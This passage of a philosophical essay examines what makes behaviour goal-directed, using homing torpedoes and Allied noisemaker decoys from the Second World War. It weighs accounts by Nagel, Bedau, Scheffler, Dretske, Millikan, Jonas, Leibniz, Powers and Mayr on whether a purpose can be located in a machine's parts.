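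### Nagel's independent variables

Nagel, a philosopher of science at Columbia University, made this thought an explicit condition. He held that a goal-directed system shows plasticity and also persistence, meaning that it adjusts, within limits, to whatever threatens to keep it from the goal. He also added a requirement from Sommerhoff. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, calls it "somewhat obscure", but it was meant to exclude cases that follow from simple physical law, such as a marble coming to rest at the bottom of a bowl.

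The variables governing the behaviour must be independent of each other, or "orthogonal". This means that at any given moment, within limits, the value of one is compatible with any value of the others.

The pendulum fails. When a bob with a mass of 1 kilogram hangs 10° from the vertical, gravity pulls it back along its arc with a force of

*mg* sin *θ* = 1 × 9.8 × sin 10° ≈ 1.7 newtons.

At 20° the force is about 3.4 newtons. For a given bob in a given place, the angle (the disturbance) determines the force (the correction), so the two are not independent variables.

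In the torpedo, the corresponding variables are the error and the rudder angle. If the target lies 20° to the left, no law of nature prevents the rudder from being to the left, in the centre or to the right. In a working torpedo the coupling moves it to the left, but if the relay is disconnected, any error can occur with any rudder angle. Nagel made the same point about Watt's governor. When it is not connected to the steam engine, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the governor's arms.

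The words "once someone disconnects the relay" are essential. Andrew Woodfield, in *Teleology* (1976), objected that disturbance and correction are not independent in a working goal-directed system, since otherwise the system would not correct anything. Nagel accepted this in 1977 and exempted any dependence that the system itself produces. His condition then requires only that the variables would be independent without the coupling.

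Distinguishing steering from being pulled also requires separating what the system brings about from what the laws of nature bring about, and that division can depend on how the system is described. If an engineer treats the torpedo's wiring as fixed, the error determines the rudder angle just as the pendulum's angle determines the force. If a physicist treats the strength of gravity as variable, the same pendulum angle is compatible with many forces. Nagel conceded that if the relation between engine speed and governor were a law of nature, the governed engine would no longer count as goal-directed.

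In 1961, Nagel himself thought it an open question whether the distinction between goal-directed and other systems always has an objective basis, and whether the same system could fall on either side depending on perspective and assumptions. Suppes (2012), in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures Teleology Revisited*, quotes a passage in which Nagel recalls that people before Newton regarded falling bodies and rising smoke as goal-directed, since each was on its way to its natural place. Better physics changed the classification. By 1977, Suppes reports, Nagel accepted that independence was relative to the known laws, as an honest admission about the state of science.

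If goal-directedness depends on how a system is described, that is a bigger problem for Nagel's definition than for the torpedo. A technician can change a torpedo's wiring but not gravity, and this difference is real however we describe the two. Nagel's critics objected that he can also bend a bowl, which changes where a ball inside it comes to rest.

### Bedau's pendulums

Pendulums and marbles in bowls are persistent and plastic, yet nobody would think they are really goal-directed. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, the philosopher Mark Bedau calls this the equilibrium problem. He tries one reading after another of Nagel's requirement, which is meant to exclude such systems, and finds a pendulum or marble that is a counterexample to nearly every one.

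Requiring a goal-directed system to be governed by at least two independent variables does not exclude pendulums. If the bob hangs from a rubber band whose length changes with the temperature, gravity and temperature are independent, but the pendulum has no more of a goal than a plain one. Requiring two independent restoring forces does not exclude pendulums either, since a magnet under a steel bob brings it back, as gravity does. Further requiring the restoring forces to be coordinated with each other excludes one of Nagel's own examples, the regulation of water in the blood. Kidneys remove water and muscles release it, each in response to the blood, and neither responds to the other.

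Bedau thinks Nagel's revised condition of 1977 fails as well. Dismantling a governor destroys the balance between disturbance and correction, but so does shattering a bowl in which a marble rolls back to the bottom, because the marble's return depends on the bowl's structure as well as on gravity.

A last proposal is that the causal connection between disturbance and correction must not be simple and direct. A guided missile passes this test. But Bedau describes a pendulum that hangs from a balloon by a rubber band, over an electromagnet powered by a distant waterfall, in a chamber whose temperature depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge. These complications don't give the pendulum a goal.

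He concludes that no amount of complexity will help, because what is missing is value. A woodpecker's search for grubs benefits the woodpecker, and a governor benefits the people who use the engine, but a marble's return to the bottom of a bowl need not benefit anything. If an animal kept its balance using an organ built like a marble in a bowl, or a person used a marble and bowl to test whether a surface was steady, the marble would move in the same way, but it would have a function and belong to a larger system that is goal-directed.

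Value is a necessary but not sufficient condition here, and Bedau allows that the condition may be met if somebody merely believed or intended that the behaviour would be of value. A homing torpedo that turns on the ship that launched it may therefore still meet the condition, because the crew intended it to do them good. For Bedau, something can be good only for a thing with interests of its own. Water is good for a plant but not for the whirlpool in a draining bath, although the whirlpool lasts only as long as water keeps flowing in. By that standard, a charged battery in the torpedo is good for the crew but not for the torpedo.

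### What a systems theorist can answer

One of Bedau's objections is that if persistence and plasticity were enough for goal-directedness, a faulty system would be directed to the wrong goal. Suppose someone has swapped the left and right hydrophone leads on a Mark 24 torpedo. It turns until its tail points at the noise, and it returns to that heading after a disturbance. A systems theorist can agree that this torpedo's behaviour is directed away from the noise. The torpedo is faulty because its function was to steer toward the noise.

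Jonas's distinction explains most of the difference between a pendulum and a torpedo. A hand that pushes a marble up the side of a bowl also gives it the energy to roll back down, and the same is true when someone lifts a pendulum or pulls a nail away from a magnet. A wave that knocks a torpedo 20° off its heading gives it no energy for the return. That energy comes from the battery, so a torpedo with a dead battery stays off course. Similarly, the energy that restores a governed engine's speed comes from the boiler, not from the load that slowed the engine.

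None of Bedau's pendulums passes this test. His most elaborate one is powered by a waterfall, but the bob's position doesn't affect how much power the magnet receives or how traffic moves on the bridge. If an engineer added a sensor that measured the bob's angle and controlled a motor that pushed the bob back, the pendulum would become a servomechanism, and it would no longer be absurd to call it goal-directed. Bedau says that real and apparent goal-directedness must differ in quality, and that systems theorists can offer only differences of quantity. But whether a signal controls a separate supply of energy is a difference of quality, and it involves no value.

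*Goal-directed systems and the good* works through only the behavioural versions of the systems account. Bedau remarks in a note that accounts based on internal feedback face analogous conclusions, and he refers to another of his papers for a general argument against every systems condition. Adding a requirement of feedback would not be enough to exclude the pendulum. Its displacement produces a force, the force produces a motion, and the motion reduces the displacement, which can be drawn as a negative feedback loop. Wimsatt (1970), in *Some Problems with the Concept of 'Feedback'*, complained that critics of the 1943 paper had attacked its behaviourism and its use of the word "teleological", while both sides accepted the concept of feedback on more or less intuitive grounds. Because the intuitive concept is broad enough to include the pendulum, the systems theorist has to specify a loop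 in which the error controls the correction without powering it.

Even that condition admits a few things that nobody built or needed. Nearly two billion years ago, uranium deposits in what is now Gabon ran as natural nuclear reactors. Groundwater slowed the neutrons enough to keep the reaction going. When the reaction grew hot, it boiled the water away and died down, then started again when water seeped back. The energy came from the uranium, and the water controlled its release. The systems theorist can require a separate receptor and effector, which the reactors lacked, or accept that the reactors were slightly goal-directed. On Bedau's account they were not goal-directed at all, because their behaviour was of no value to anything.

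It is hard to see what could settle that last disagreement. Okasha points out that Nagel and his contemporaries assumed they already knew which phenomena were goal-directed, apart from a few problem cases, and tested their definitions against that knowledge. He doubts that they were entitled to do so. If the verdict on the pendulum is only a habit of speech, a definition doesn't fail just because it disagrees with that habit in odd cases. The torpedo is a clearer case, because it passes every test the systems theorists proposed, allowing for the repairs to Nagel's, and on Bedau's account the crew's intentions supply the value.

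So the torpedo's behaviour is goal-directed, unlike the pendulum's, but it doesn't follow that the torpedo has a purpose of its own. Braithwaite, Sommerhoff and Nagel set out to define goal-directedness without mentioning anyone who wants the goal, so a device can satisfy their definitions even when the goal matters to nobody. Bedau's account does include someone to whom the goal matters, but for the torpedo that is the crew.

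## What the device is seeking: the ship, the noise or a balanced signal

A homing torpedo that hits a ship has usually also reached the source of a noise and turned until its left and right signals match. Any of these three results could be the goal of its behaviour, and a hit gives no reason to prefer one. In the autumn of 1943 Allied escorts began to tow a noisemaker, which a torpedo could home on, matching its signals and reaching the source of the noise without hitting the ship.

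### The noisemaker behind the ship

German submarines introduced their acoustic torpedo between 20 and 22 September 1943, against the Atlantic convoys ONS 18 and ON 202. They sank six merchant ships and three escorts, and damaged a fourth escort. According to *Countermeasures to the German Acoustic Torpedo*, acoustic torpedoes damaged the fourth escort and sank at least two of the other three. The main type, the T-5, steered by two hydrophones in its nose.

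The Allies had a countermeasure almost ready, because they already used noisemakers to sweep acoustic mines. When a ship pulled two parallel steel bars sideways through the water, the flow between them knocked them together, which made much more noise than the ship did. The American version, FXR, was in production by July 1943. The British FOXER used two noisemakers side by side. According to Legion Magazine, work on the Canadian version, CAT, began on 21 September, sea trials followed the next day, and 400 sets were on their way to ships within days. The Anti-Submarine Warfare Division's *South-West Pacific Anti-Submarine Report* (1943), issued that November, places the FXR 500 feet behind the escort.

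A simple calculation shows why the noisemaker wins. Sound pressure falls roughly in proportion to distance, and a noisemaker 12 decibels louder than the ship produces about four times the pressure at the same distance. If it is 200 yards behind the propellers, then at a point between the two, *x* yards from the propellers, the ship is the louder source only if

*x* < (200 − *x*)/4, which means *x* < 40.

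The hydrophones are more sensitive in some directions than in others, which complicates the estimate, but *Countermeasures to the German Acoustic Torpedo* gives a similar figure. As long as the noisemaker is ahead of the torpedo, the ship's sound does not affect the steering beyond about 50 yards.

Accounts differ on what happened to a torpedo that followed the noisemaker. According to Legion Magazine, it exploded harmlessly away from the ship. The Canadian designers hoped to "run it to exhaustion", according to Acoustics Today (2018), and American trials suggest this was more likely. In June 1944 the US Navy captured a submarine with two T-5s aboard, and that October observers watched 20 runs with captured torpedoes. No torpedo passed directly over the noisemaker. When the ship travelled at 15 knots or more, the torpedo could not catch up and wove back and forth behind.

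Suppose a torpedo strikes a noisemaker and the ship sails on. Depending on what it was seeking, the torpedo may have failed to reach the ship, succeeded in reaching a noise, or succeeded in balancing its signals.

### Silence, substitution and empty water

Saying that the torpedo seeks the ship, the noise or a balanced signal implies something about what it would do on other runs. If we assume for now that its goal is whatever it corrects toward, then it cannot be fooled.

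| Situation | If the goal is the ship | If the goal is the noise | If the goal is matching signals | What the T-5 does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship nearby falls silent | Keeps steering for the ship | Has nothing to steer for | Has no reason to turn | Circles, or resumes its gyroscope course |
| Ship tows a louder noisemaker | Steers for the ship | Steers for the noisemaker | Steers for the noisemaker | Steers for the noisemaker |
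| Ship tows two equal noisemakers | Steers for the ship | Steers for one of them | May steer between them | Steers for one of them or between them |

The ship is a poor candidate for what the torpedo is seeking. When a ship slows from 15 knots to 7, it becomes so much quieter that the torpedo can home on it from only about a fifth of the distance, though the ship is as large and solid as before.

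The case of the two noisemakers supports the view that the torpedo seeks matching signals rather than noise. If one is to the left and the other to the right, equally loud and at the same distance, the signals match when the torpedo points at the empty water between them. American analysts called this point the "acoustic center of gravity". Someone who thinks the goal is the noise can answer that the torpedo is heading for the wrong place, just as a person who walks toward the singer in a stereo recording ends up between two loudspeakers.

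The torpedo's behaviour when no source is nearby favours the view that it seeks the noise rather than a balanced signal. Both hydrophones then pick up only the background, so their signals already match, and a torpedo whose goal was matching signals would have nothing to correct. The T-5's response depended on a switch that the crew set before firing. On the setting for shots from ahead of the target, it kept turning in its tightest circle, so that after the usual miss on the first pass it would come round and pick up the propellers again. On the setting for shots from behind, it went back to its gyroscope course after several seconds without a difference between the signals.

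But that explanation of the circling relies on what the engineers were trying to achieve. The circuit only kept the rudder hard over until the opposite channel was louder by about 2 decibels. For the same reason, the T-5 never settled on matching signals, even when a ship lay straight ahead, and instead swung back and forth past the point where they matched. Matching signals can still be its goal, but only as a state it keeps passing through.

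### Scheffler's two objections

In the late 1950s, the Harvard philosopher Israel Scheffler used this kind of uncertainty in *Thoughts on teleology* to argue against feedback accounts of purpose. He objected that the object of a purpose may be missing, and that one course of behaviour leads to many end states, any of which could be the goal.

Rosenblueth and colleagues held that goal-directed behaviour requires signals from the goal at some time while it is happening. But a man can search his coat for keys he left on a train. He is certainly looking for his keys, though no signal from them guides his hands.

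The noisemaker creates the same difficulty for the torpedo. A T-5 could start homing on a loud noisemaker from a mile away and never pick up the ship. If its goal is the ship, it receives no signal from its goal, and its run is not teleological in the 1943 sense, even though the hydrophones, circuits and rudder work just as they would in a run at a ship. If its goal is whatever sends the signals, the run is teleological, but then the torpedo can never home on the wrong thing.

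Scheffler's objection about multiple goals is close to Taylor's doubt that anyone could pick out a machine's goal without bringing in human purposes. Scheffler's objection applies to Braithwaite's plasticity as well as to feedback. A torpedo can both hit a hull and open a gap in the convoy's defences from many starting positions, so the number of routes doesn't show which of the two is the goal.

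*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) illustrates the problem with a mouse heading for a piece of cheese. The mouse's goal could be that piece, any cheese, or an end to hunger. The paper suggests testing this by substitution, such as replacing the piece with another, or separating the cheese from its proteins to see which the mouse goes for. More generally, one goal may require all the conditions that another does plus one more, and it is then "highly non-trivial" to tell which of the two a creature is directed toward.

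Such distinctions mattered in practice for torpedoes. The T-5 steered toward the propellers, or perhaps toward the bubbles collapsing in the wake just behind them. About 63 percent of its probable hits on antisubmarine ships were near the stern, where the crew could often contain the damage. It sank 44 percent of the antisubmarine ships it hit, compared with 84 percent for other torpedoes.

### What the torpedo would have done

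One reply to Scheffler defines the device's goal by both what it does and what it would do under other conditions. This deals with the problem of the missing object. A T-5 circling in an empty sea would turn toward a ship that came within range, and this is true even if no such ship exists, just as a glass can be fragile even if nothing ever strikes it.

The same reply helps with the problem of multiple goals, because it lets an experimenter separate end states that normally occur together. When the ship and the noise are in different places, the torpedo follows the noise. Further tests would narrow down the kind of noise. The T-5 was most sensitive at about 27,500 cycles per second, which is above the range of human hearing. American researchers expected acoustic torpedoes to ignore sounds made of separate bursts, such as machine-gun fire into the water, at fewer than about 20 bursts per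 second.

The more exact these tests become, the more the description of the goal becomes a description of the receptors. Under such a description, a torpedo can still fail by being too slow or running out of power, but it can't pursue the wrong kind of target, because anything it turns toward is the right kind by definition.

A defender could count only what the torpedo would do in normal conditions. If those conditions contain no noisemakers, the torpedo reliably steers for ships, and a noisemaker diverts it. But by January 1944 the FXR noisemaker was coming into general use on the larger American escorts, so noisemakers were a normal part of the T-5's surroundings. Calling them abnormal because they keep the torpedo from its target assumes that the target was the ship.

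Further experiments may remove even the noise. Researchers who studied the T-5's electronics put noisemaker sound equally into both channels and added ship noise to one. The ship noise could move the rudder once it was about as strong as the noisemaker sound. An engineer could go further and connect a torpedo on a workbench to a simulator that changed the two signals whenever the rudder moved. The torpedo would then bring the signals toward a match without a ship, water or any source of sound.

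Matched signals therefore occur in more cases than the noise does, but they aren't the only correct answer to what the device is seeking. At sea, the torpedo can match its signals only by turning its hull relative to something outside it, and the simulator works because it imitates that relation. Someone studying the torpedo in the water can reasonably say that it steers toward a noise, and someone studying its circuits that it equalises two signals. Both describe the same feedback loop without mentioning a ship.

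### What the signal is for

If the designers' intentions determine what a homing torpedo seeks, it seeks ships. The designers wanted a weapon that hit ships, and they used noise because ships make it. On this view, a torpedo that strikes a noisemaker has failed.

But the answer depends on whose intentions count. Prisoners told the Allies that the weapon was mainly for use against escorts, yet 19 of its 51 probable hits were on merchant vessels. When the Americans ran captured T-5s in October 1944, they hoped the torpedoes would follow the noisemaker. If the goal is fixed by the user's intention, the goal changed when the Americans began using the torpedoes, although the wiring stayed the same. If it is fixed by the designer's intention, the Americans' hopes made no difference. Either way, the goal depends on people's intentions and cannot be found by examining the torpedo.

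Philosophers of mind have proposed a reply that looks more promising, because it concerns the signal inside the device. A fuel gauge stuck at "full" is wrong about the tank because its function is to indicate how much fuel there is. Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan used functions of this kind to explain how a state inside an animal can misrepresent the world. Barandiaran and Rama point out in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness* that something can be in error only if it fails to meet a norm. In the classical theories, natural selection supplies the norm, because a trait's function is the effect for which selection favoured it.

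Dretske's essay *Misrepresentation* (1986) discusses a case very like the noisemaker. Certain bacteria contain tiny magnets that line them up with the earth's magnetic field, as a compass needle lines up with it. In the northern hemisphere the field slopes downward toward the north, so bacteria that swim along it move down, away from the oxygen near the surface, which is poisonous to them. A bar magnet can lead them up to their deaths. The field turns the bacteria by force, but that does not affect the question about function. The magnets are working perfectly if their function is to indicate the direction of the magnetic field, but they have misled the bacterium if their function is to indicate where there is little oxygen.

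Millikan decides what a signal is about by looking at what uses it. Swimming where the signal directed it helped the bacterium's ancestors only when it took them to water with little oxygen, so for her the signal is about such water. By the same reasoning, a stronger signal on the torpedo's left is about a ship to the left, because steering left helps to sink ships only if a ship is there. If a noisemaker causes the signal, the signal is false. Karen Neander, who also bases functions on natural selection, prefers to look at what the receptor is built to respond to. On her view, a frog's eye indicates something small, dark and moving, even when the frog snaps at a pellet instead of a fly. By that reasoning, the torpedo's signal is true even when a noisemaker causes it, because there is a loud noise in that direction.

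Even if Millikan's approach is the better one, it does not imply that the torpedo's workings alone make the ship what it seeks. Natural selection never acted on torpedoes, so their functions come from their designers, much as Dretske held that a gauge has its function because people give it one. A navy could build an exact copy of the T-5 to recover lost noisemakers. The copy would follow the same courses, but its left signal would have the function of indicating a noisemaker rather than a ship.

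Barandiaran and Rama look for norms in the present organisation of a living thing. The heart has the function of pumping blood because the other organs need this to maintain themselves, and the heart in turn needs those organs. This account doesn't appeal to history, but it gives the torpedo no norm that concerns ships, because none of the torpedo's parts needs to reach a ship to keep working, and a successful hit destroys them all.

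### Clues that a decoy cannot imitate

A torpedo with better receptors would be harder to deceive. In *Grounds for Cognition*, Bogdan (1994) distinguishes simple guidance, which relies heavily on regularities in nature, from guidance that locates a specific, distant goal by combining internal signs of the goal's properties. The T-5 used simple guidance. It relied on steady, high-pitched noise in the open sea usually coming from ships, a regularity that the noisemaker ended.

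Each receptor added to a torpedo reduces the number of things that could pass for a ship and gives the other side one more property to imitate. The T-4, which preceded the T-5, had a magnetic attachment on its exploder, so a steel hull could set it off without a direct hit. American researchers therefore considered surrounding the FXR decoy with a magnetic field.

But a torpedo that a perfect imitation would fool may still have the ship as its goal. A collector who buys a forged Vermeer wanted a real one, and he shows it by returning the picture when he learns of the forgery. A torpedo could do something similar, though simpler. After running through a source of noise without touching anything solid, it could ignore that source and search for another. This would show that it used the noise only as a clue.

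The T-5 had no such mechanism. If it overran the noisemaker and still picked up the sound, it circled back. The way it worked is therefore evidence that it sought the noise or matching signals, but not that it sought the ship. The improved torpedo would come closer to seeking the ship, since its target would have to be both noisy and solid, but it would also pursue a raft with a loud enough engine.

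## Searching the parts for the purpose

Someone who has decided what a torpedo seeks, whether a ship, a noise or a balanced signal, can still ask which component has the purpose of reaching it. In his 1953 critique, Jonas looked for such a component and found none. His argument works by elimination:

1. A homing torpedo consists of a propulsion engine, a receptor, a transmission, an amplifier, relays and steering gear.
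2. Each of these only levels out some difference of energy or potential.
3. Nothing that only levels out such a difference is related to the hit.
4. The purpose of hitting the target could reside only in something related to the hit.
5. Therefore the purpose resides in no part of the torpedo.

Premise 2 fits much of the Mark 24 torpedo well. The battery runs down as it drives the propeller. In the Bell version, the rudder motor runs until the combined voltage from the hydrophones and the potentiometer falls to zero. The amplifier fits less well because it increases the difference between the left and right signals. It needs a battery to do this, so another difference levels out while it works. The premise is true of the amplifier in that sense, but it is then also true of anything that runs, including a muscle.

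"Related to the hit" is harder to define. Every part on the list helps to cause the hit, and the engineers included every part to help produce hits, so premise 3 is false in either of those senses. Jonas needs a narrower sense, in which a part's own activity depends on whether the torpedo reaches the target. The relay finishes its activity once the voltages cancel, and whether the torpedo hits the submarine half a minute later or misses makes no difference to what the relay did. Premise 3 is plausible in this sense.

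The list leaves out the exploder, which does respond to the hit. But the exploder is a poor place to look for the purpose, because it does nothing to get the torpedo to its target, and the same exploder could be fitted to a torpedo that ran straight. So a part can be related to the hit, even in the narrow sense, without being a serious candidate for where the purpose is.

Even if all the premises are true, the conclusion applies only to the parts, not to the whole. The Mark 24 torpedo weighed 680 pounds and could home, although no part of it weighed that much or could home. Jonas also argued separately that the whole is not the kind of thing that could have a purpose.

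### Leibniz's mill

Philosophers searched machines in this way long before torpedoes existed. In *Monadology*, a short treatise he began in 1714, Leibniz imagines a machine that can think, feel and perceive, enlarged in the same proportions until a visitor can walk into it as into a mill. The visitor finds only parts that act on one another, and nothing that would explain a perception. Leibniz concludes that perception belongs to a simple substance, meaning one without parts, and not to a composite or a machine.

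The mill illustrates that a mechanical explanation can use only the size, shape and motion of pieces of matter. It adds no premise to Leibniz's argument, as *Leibniz’s Mill Argument Against Mechanical Materialism Revisited* points out. Leibniz also assumed that a body has only the properties its nature can account for. So if size, shape and motion cannot account for perception, no merely mechanical body perceives.

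Leibniz's argument covers more than Jonas's elimination does. Jonas takes the parts one at a time, while Leibniz's visitor watches them push each other, so he also sees how they are connected. Leibniz also concludes that the machine as a whole does not perceive. On one reading, this is because he defines perception as a state that represents many things in a single unified being, and a machine always consists of separable pieces. If that reason is good, neither the mill nor any wheel in it can perceive.

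Leibniz supposes that the machine perceives and asks what in it could explain this. Everyone knows from his own case that perception exists, so an account that leaves it out is incomplete. The torpedo's purpose can't be taken for granted in the same way. An engineer can explain every turn of the rudder by sound, voltages and the relay, and Jonas and the cyberneticists disagreed about whether that explanation leaves anything out. If a visitor to an enlarged torpedo found no purpose in it, that would not show that his account was incomplete.

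Leibniz held that every composite is a collection of simple substances, and that each of these has perceptions and an appetite, an inner tendency to pass from one perception to another. On this view, even the torpedo's ultimate constituents would have ends, though it wouldn't follow that any of them has an appetite for reaching a submarine.

### A stored setting

Jonas treats all the parts alike, but in many machines one part seems a much better candidate than the rest for where the purpose is. One example is the setting on a thermostat. If a householder moves it from 18° to 21°, the heating warms the room to 21°.

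*A Psychological Perspective on Purpose* uses the example of a car's cruise control. When the driver presses the "set" button at 65 miles per hour, the system stores an electrical signal that represents this speed. A sensor produces a second signal from the rotation of the wheels. A component called a comparator subtracts one signal from the other, and the throttle corrects the difference by negative feedback. The system cannot detect hills or headwinds, but it can correct for them using only the difference between the two signals.

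William Powers, a physicist and engineer, made such signals the basis of a theory of human and animal behaviour. Richard Marken explains in his foreword to Powers's *Living Control Systems* (1989) that a control system acts to keep what it perceives in line with a reference for what it should perceive. On this theory, a driver controls the speedometer reading he sees, not the movements of his foot, which he lets vary with the road to keep the reading where he wants it. A diagram based on Powers's work includes a component labelled "purpose", which supplies the reference signal to the comparator.

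Powers stressed that the driver's reference comes from inside him, whereas a person supplies the machine's reference. Nobody can change the speed the driver wants by pressing a button. A passenger can ask him to slow down, but he may speed up to annoy the passenger.

The stored signal determines which speed the cruise control corrects toward. If the driver changes the setting from 65 to 50, the car returns to 50 after every hill, but if a mechanic instead fits a stronger engine or a new throttle, it still returns to 65. So Jonas's premise that no part is related to the goal looks wrong for this machine.

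But it does so only in combination with the sensor. If the owner fits tyres with a 10 percent larger circumference, the same stored signal now keeps the car at 71.5 miles per hour, because the two signals still match when the wheels turn at the same rate as before.

### A reference that no part stores

The Mark 24's horizontal steering circuit subtracted the signal on one side of the torpedo from the signal on the other. Both signals came from the water, and the circuit had nothing like the cruise control's stored signal. The reference state, an error of zero, was the heading at which the two signals matched. That heading pointed at the target because the torpedo had similar hydrophones in matching positions on its two sides, and because the circuit amplified their signals equally before subtracting.

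A small fault shows how many parts share in this. Suppose that, for a source near the bow, each hydrophone's signal rises by 2 percent for every degree that the source lies toward its side. With the source *θ* degrees to the left, the left signal is 1 + 0.02*θ* and the right signal is 1 − 0.02*θ*. They match when *θ* is zero. If the left amplifier is 10 percent too strong, they match when

1.1 × (1 + 0.02*θ*) = 1 − 0.02*θ*,

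which gives *θ* ≈ −2.4. The torpedo now settles with its target 2.4° to the right of its nose. Nobody has entered the number 2.4 anywhere in the torpedo, and a right-hand hydrophone about 9 percent less sensitive than the left would have had the same effect. Designers did struggle with this. According to the Naval Submarine League, matching the left and right amplifiers was so difficult that early systems used a single amplifier and switched it back and forth between the two sides.

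"Zero difference" doesn't identify a goal by itself either. *Guiding means for self-propelled torpedoes*, a US patent, describes a torpedo that sends out two beams of high-pitched sound and runs straight as long as the reflections from both are about equally strong. A crew launches it into a ship's wake, and it follows the wake to the stern. Its reference, like the Mark 24's, is a balance between two signals, but it balances them by staying in the disturbed water, while the Mark 24 does so by pointing at a noise.

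Some torpedoes store a value temporarily. In *Transducer pitch control for echo controlled torpedo*, another patent, condensers hold a voltage for several seconds between echoes. That voltage depends on where the target was at the last echo, so it records the error that the steering then reduces and doesn't set the state that the steering aims at.

The Mark 24's depth control was closer to the cruise control, since it had a set depth and a ceiling. Submarines fired a later torpedo, the Mark 27, at the escorts hunting them. Its first version was a Mark 24 with few changes: wooden rails to fit the launching tube, new starting and arming controls, and a floor in place of the ceiling. Without the ceiling, the torpedo could reach ships on the surface, and the floor kept it away from the submarine that had fired it. The Naval Submarine League counts 106 fired at escorts, with 24 ships sunk and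 nine damaged. Replacing one depth switch changed which vessels the torpedo could attack, although it still steered toward the louder side.

### A program

The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr proposed a different source of goal-directedness. In a 1974 definition that Nahas quotes, he called a process teleonomic if it "owes its goal-directedness to the operation of a program". For living things he meant the genetic program, the coded information that guides an organism's development and behaviour. Natural selection shapes this program over many generations, and each organism carries it out.

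*The Idea of Teleology* (Mayr, 1992) gives the example of a wood thrush that migrates to a warmer climate to escape the winter. The program that guides the migration exists before the bird sets off, so Mayr's explanation, like that of Rosenblueth and colleagues, doesn't require a future event to act on the present.

The purpose might be in the program, and Mayr once came close to putting it there. In a 1961 passage that appears in *Darwin-L Message Log 1:153* (1993), he writes that an individual's purposive action, insofar as it depends on the genetic code, is no more or less purposive than the actions of a suitably programmed computer. By 1992 he was avoiding the word "purpose". He argues that "purpose" and "intention" raise psychological questions that he didn't need to answer, while "goal-directed" only describes a process. A torpedo with a program could therefore be teleonomic without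 having the kind of purpose that Jonas said it lacked.

Later torpedoes had something like a program. According to the specifications NavWeaps gives for the Mark 35, a crew could choose how far the torpedo ran before searching, whether it searched upward or downward, which way it circled, and between what depths. The Mark 24 had much less, though another Naval Submarine League account mentions a preset circle in which it searched before homing. These settings determine where a torpedo looks for a target, but not which way it turns when the sound is louder on its left.

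That turn comes from the wiring, which one could call a program with the single instruction "turn toward the louder side". But no part of the torpedo stores this instruction in code or reads it. The voltage across the relay determines which way it closes. If the wiring still counts as a program, then a program need not be a separate component, and this candidate becomes the torpedo's organisation, or how its parts are connected.

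So the behaviour of the simplest homing torpedo is goal-directed even though its steering has neither a stored reference nor a program. Goal-directedness therefore requires neither, though either may contribute to it in other machines.

### Taking the torpedo apart

One way to look for the purpose more systematically is to remove each part in turn. A technician first watches what the torpedo does without the part, then puts the part on a bench and asks what remains of the goal. For the Bell version of the Mark 24, the results would be roughly these:

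| Part | Torpedo without the part | Part alone on a bench |
|---|---|---|
| Battery | Does not run | Could light a lamp |
| Left hydrophone | Turns right at any loud sound | Converts sound to a voltage, whatever the source |
| Amplifiers | Cannot steer by sound | Strengthen any signal in their range |
| Relay | Rudder stops following the signals | Switches any suitable current |
| Rudder motor | Rudder stays where it is | Turns any shaft that fits |
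| Rudder potentiometer | Swings the rudder hard over, but probably still homes | Varies a voltage when someone turns it |
| Pressure gauge | Loses its search depth and its ceiling | Responds to pressure |

The first half of the test is too broad. The torpedo stops homing without its battery, but it stops doing everything else too, and nobody would look for the purpose in the battery. If a device needs a part to reach its goal, we can conclude only that the part contributes. The potentiometer fails even this half of the test, since the Harvard trials found that a rudder that swung fully from side to side worked equally well.

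The second half excludes every part, because nothing on the bench is directed toward a submarine or toward noise. The circuit that subtracts the two signals comes closest, because it still gives zero when its inputs match. But it would compare brightness if the technician connected it to two light cells, or weights if he connected it to two scales. The cruise control's stored signal is excluded for the same reason. On a bench it is only a voltage, which might stand for 65 miles per hour in one machine and 20° in another.

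A more useful test is to alter one part while everything else keeps working, and see whether the device now corrects toward something different. The cruise control's setting passes this test. So does the Mark 27's depth switch, if the choice of vessels counts as part of the goal. Several parts of the Mark 24's horizontal steering also pass. Altering either amplifier can shift the final heading by a few degrees, and swapping the hydrophone leads reverses it. But the leads are identical and undamaged, and the swap changes only where each one is connected.

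### Specifying a goal and having a purpose

A part that passes this last test at least partly specifies the goal, because the state toward which the device corrects depends on that part. The battery does not specify the goal in this way, and Jonas's premise 3 obscures the difference. To keep the premise, he would have to say that a cruise control's setting is unrelated to the speed the car maintains, which is false.

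His conclusion does not need that premise, because specifying a goal is not the same as having a purpose. A parcel's label specifies where the parcel should go, and a clerk can change the destination by changing the label, but the label has no purpose of its own. In the same way, the Mark 27's depth switch helped determine that the torpedo would attack escorts, but the sailors, not the switch, wanted to protect the submarine. The switch would have worked the same way in a tank with no submarine in it.

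The component labelled "purpose" in the diagram of Powers's theory raises the same problem. The label may just describe the component's function, which is to supply a reference signal. But if it means that this component has the purpose and the rest of the organism merely serves it, then the component is a small agent, and the question becomes what inside that agent has the purpose. Powers explained reference signals as coming from many parts, arranged in a hierarchy of control systems, and did not propose such an agent.

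Nahas objects more broadly to both the cybernetic and the teleonomic accounts, arguing that a goal must belong to an agent. A critic of Jonas could reply that this assumes the point in dispute, since the torpedo was supposed to test whether a goal needs an agent. But even a critic who thinks a torpedo can have a purpose without desires has little reason to assign that purpose to the depth switch. A human pilot would be a part of the vehicle with a purpose of his own, but only because he is already a subject.

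### The same search through a brain

The obvious objection to Jonas is that a search through a brain would also find no purpose. In Taylor's example, a man walks to the kitchen for a glass of water. A nerve impulse in his brain consists largely of sodium ions flowing into a cell and potassium ions flowing out, each from where they are more concentrated to where they are less. This is what Jonas meant by levelling out. No single nerve cell wants water, and a cell's activity continues whether or not the man gets to drink. By the same reasoning that ruled out the relay, the purpose is not in any part of the brain.

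Some nerve cells may well be better candidates than others. Suppose a surgeon could alter one signal in the man's brain so that he went for bread instead. That signal would help specify his goal, as the setting does in a cruise control, but the man would want the bread, not the signal.

The man has a purpose even though none of his nerve cells does, so the fact that no part of a thing has a purpose doesn't show that the thing has none. But the objection doesn't show that the torpedo has a purpose. A search through the grains of a stone would also find no purpose, and nobody thinks the stone has one. Because the search gives the same result for the man, the torpedo and the stone, we can't use it to determine which of them has a purpose.

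Jonas can accept all this. His claim about the torpedo's parts could still be true, and he had a second argument about the torpedo as a whole. But if he counts the failure to find a purpose in the parts as evidence that the torpedo has none, he must also count the same failure in the man as evidence that the man has none.

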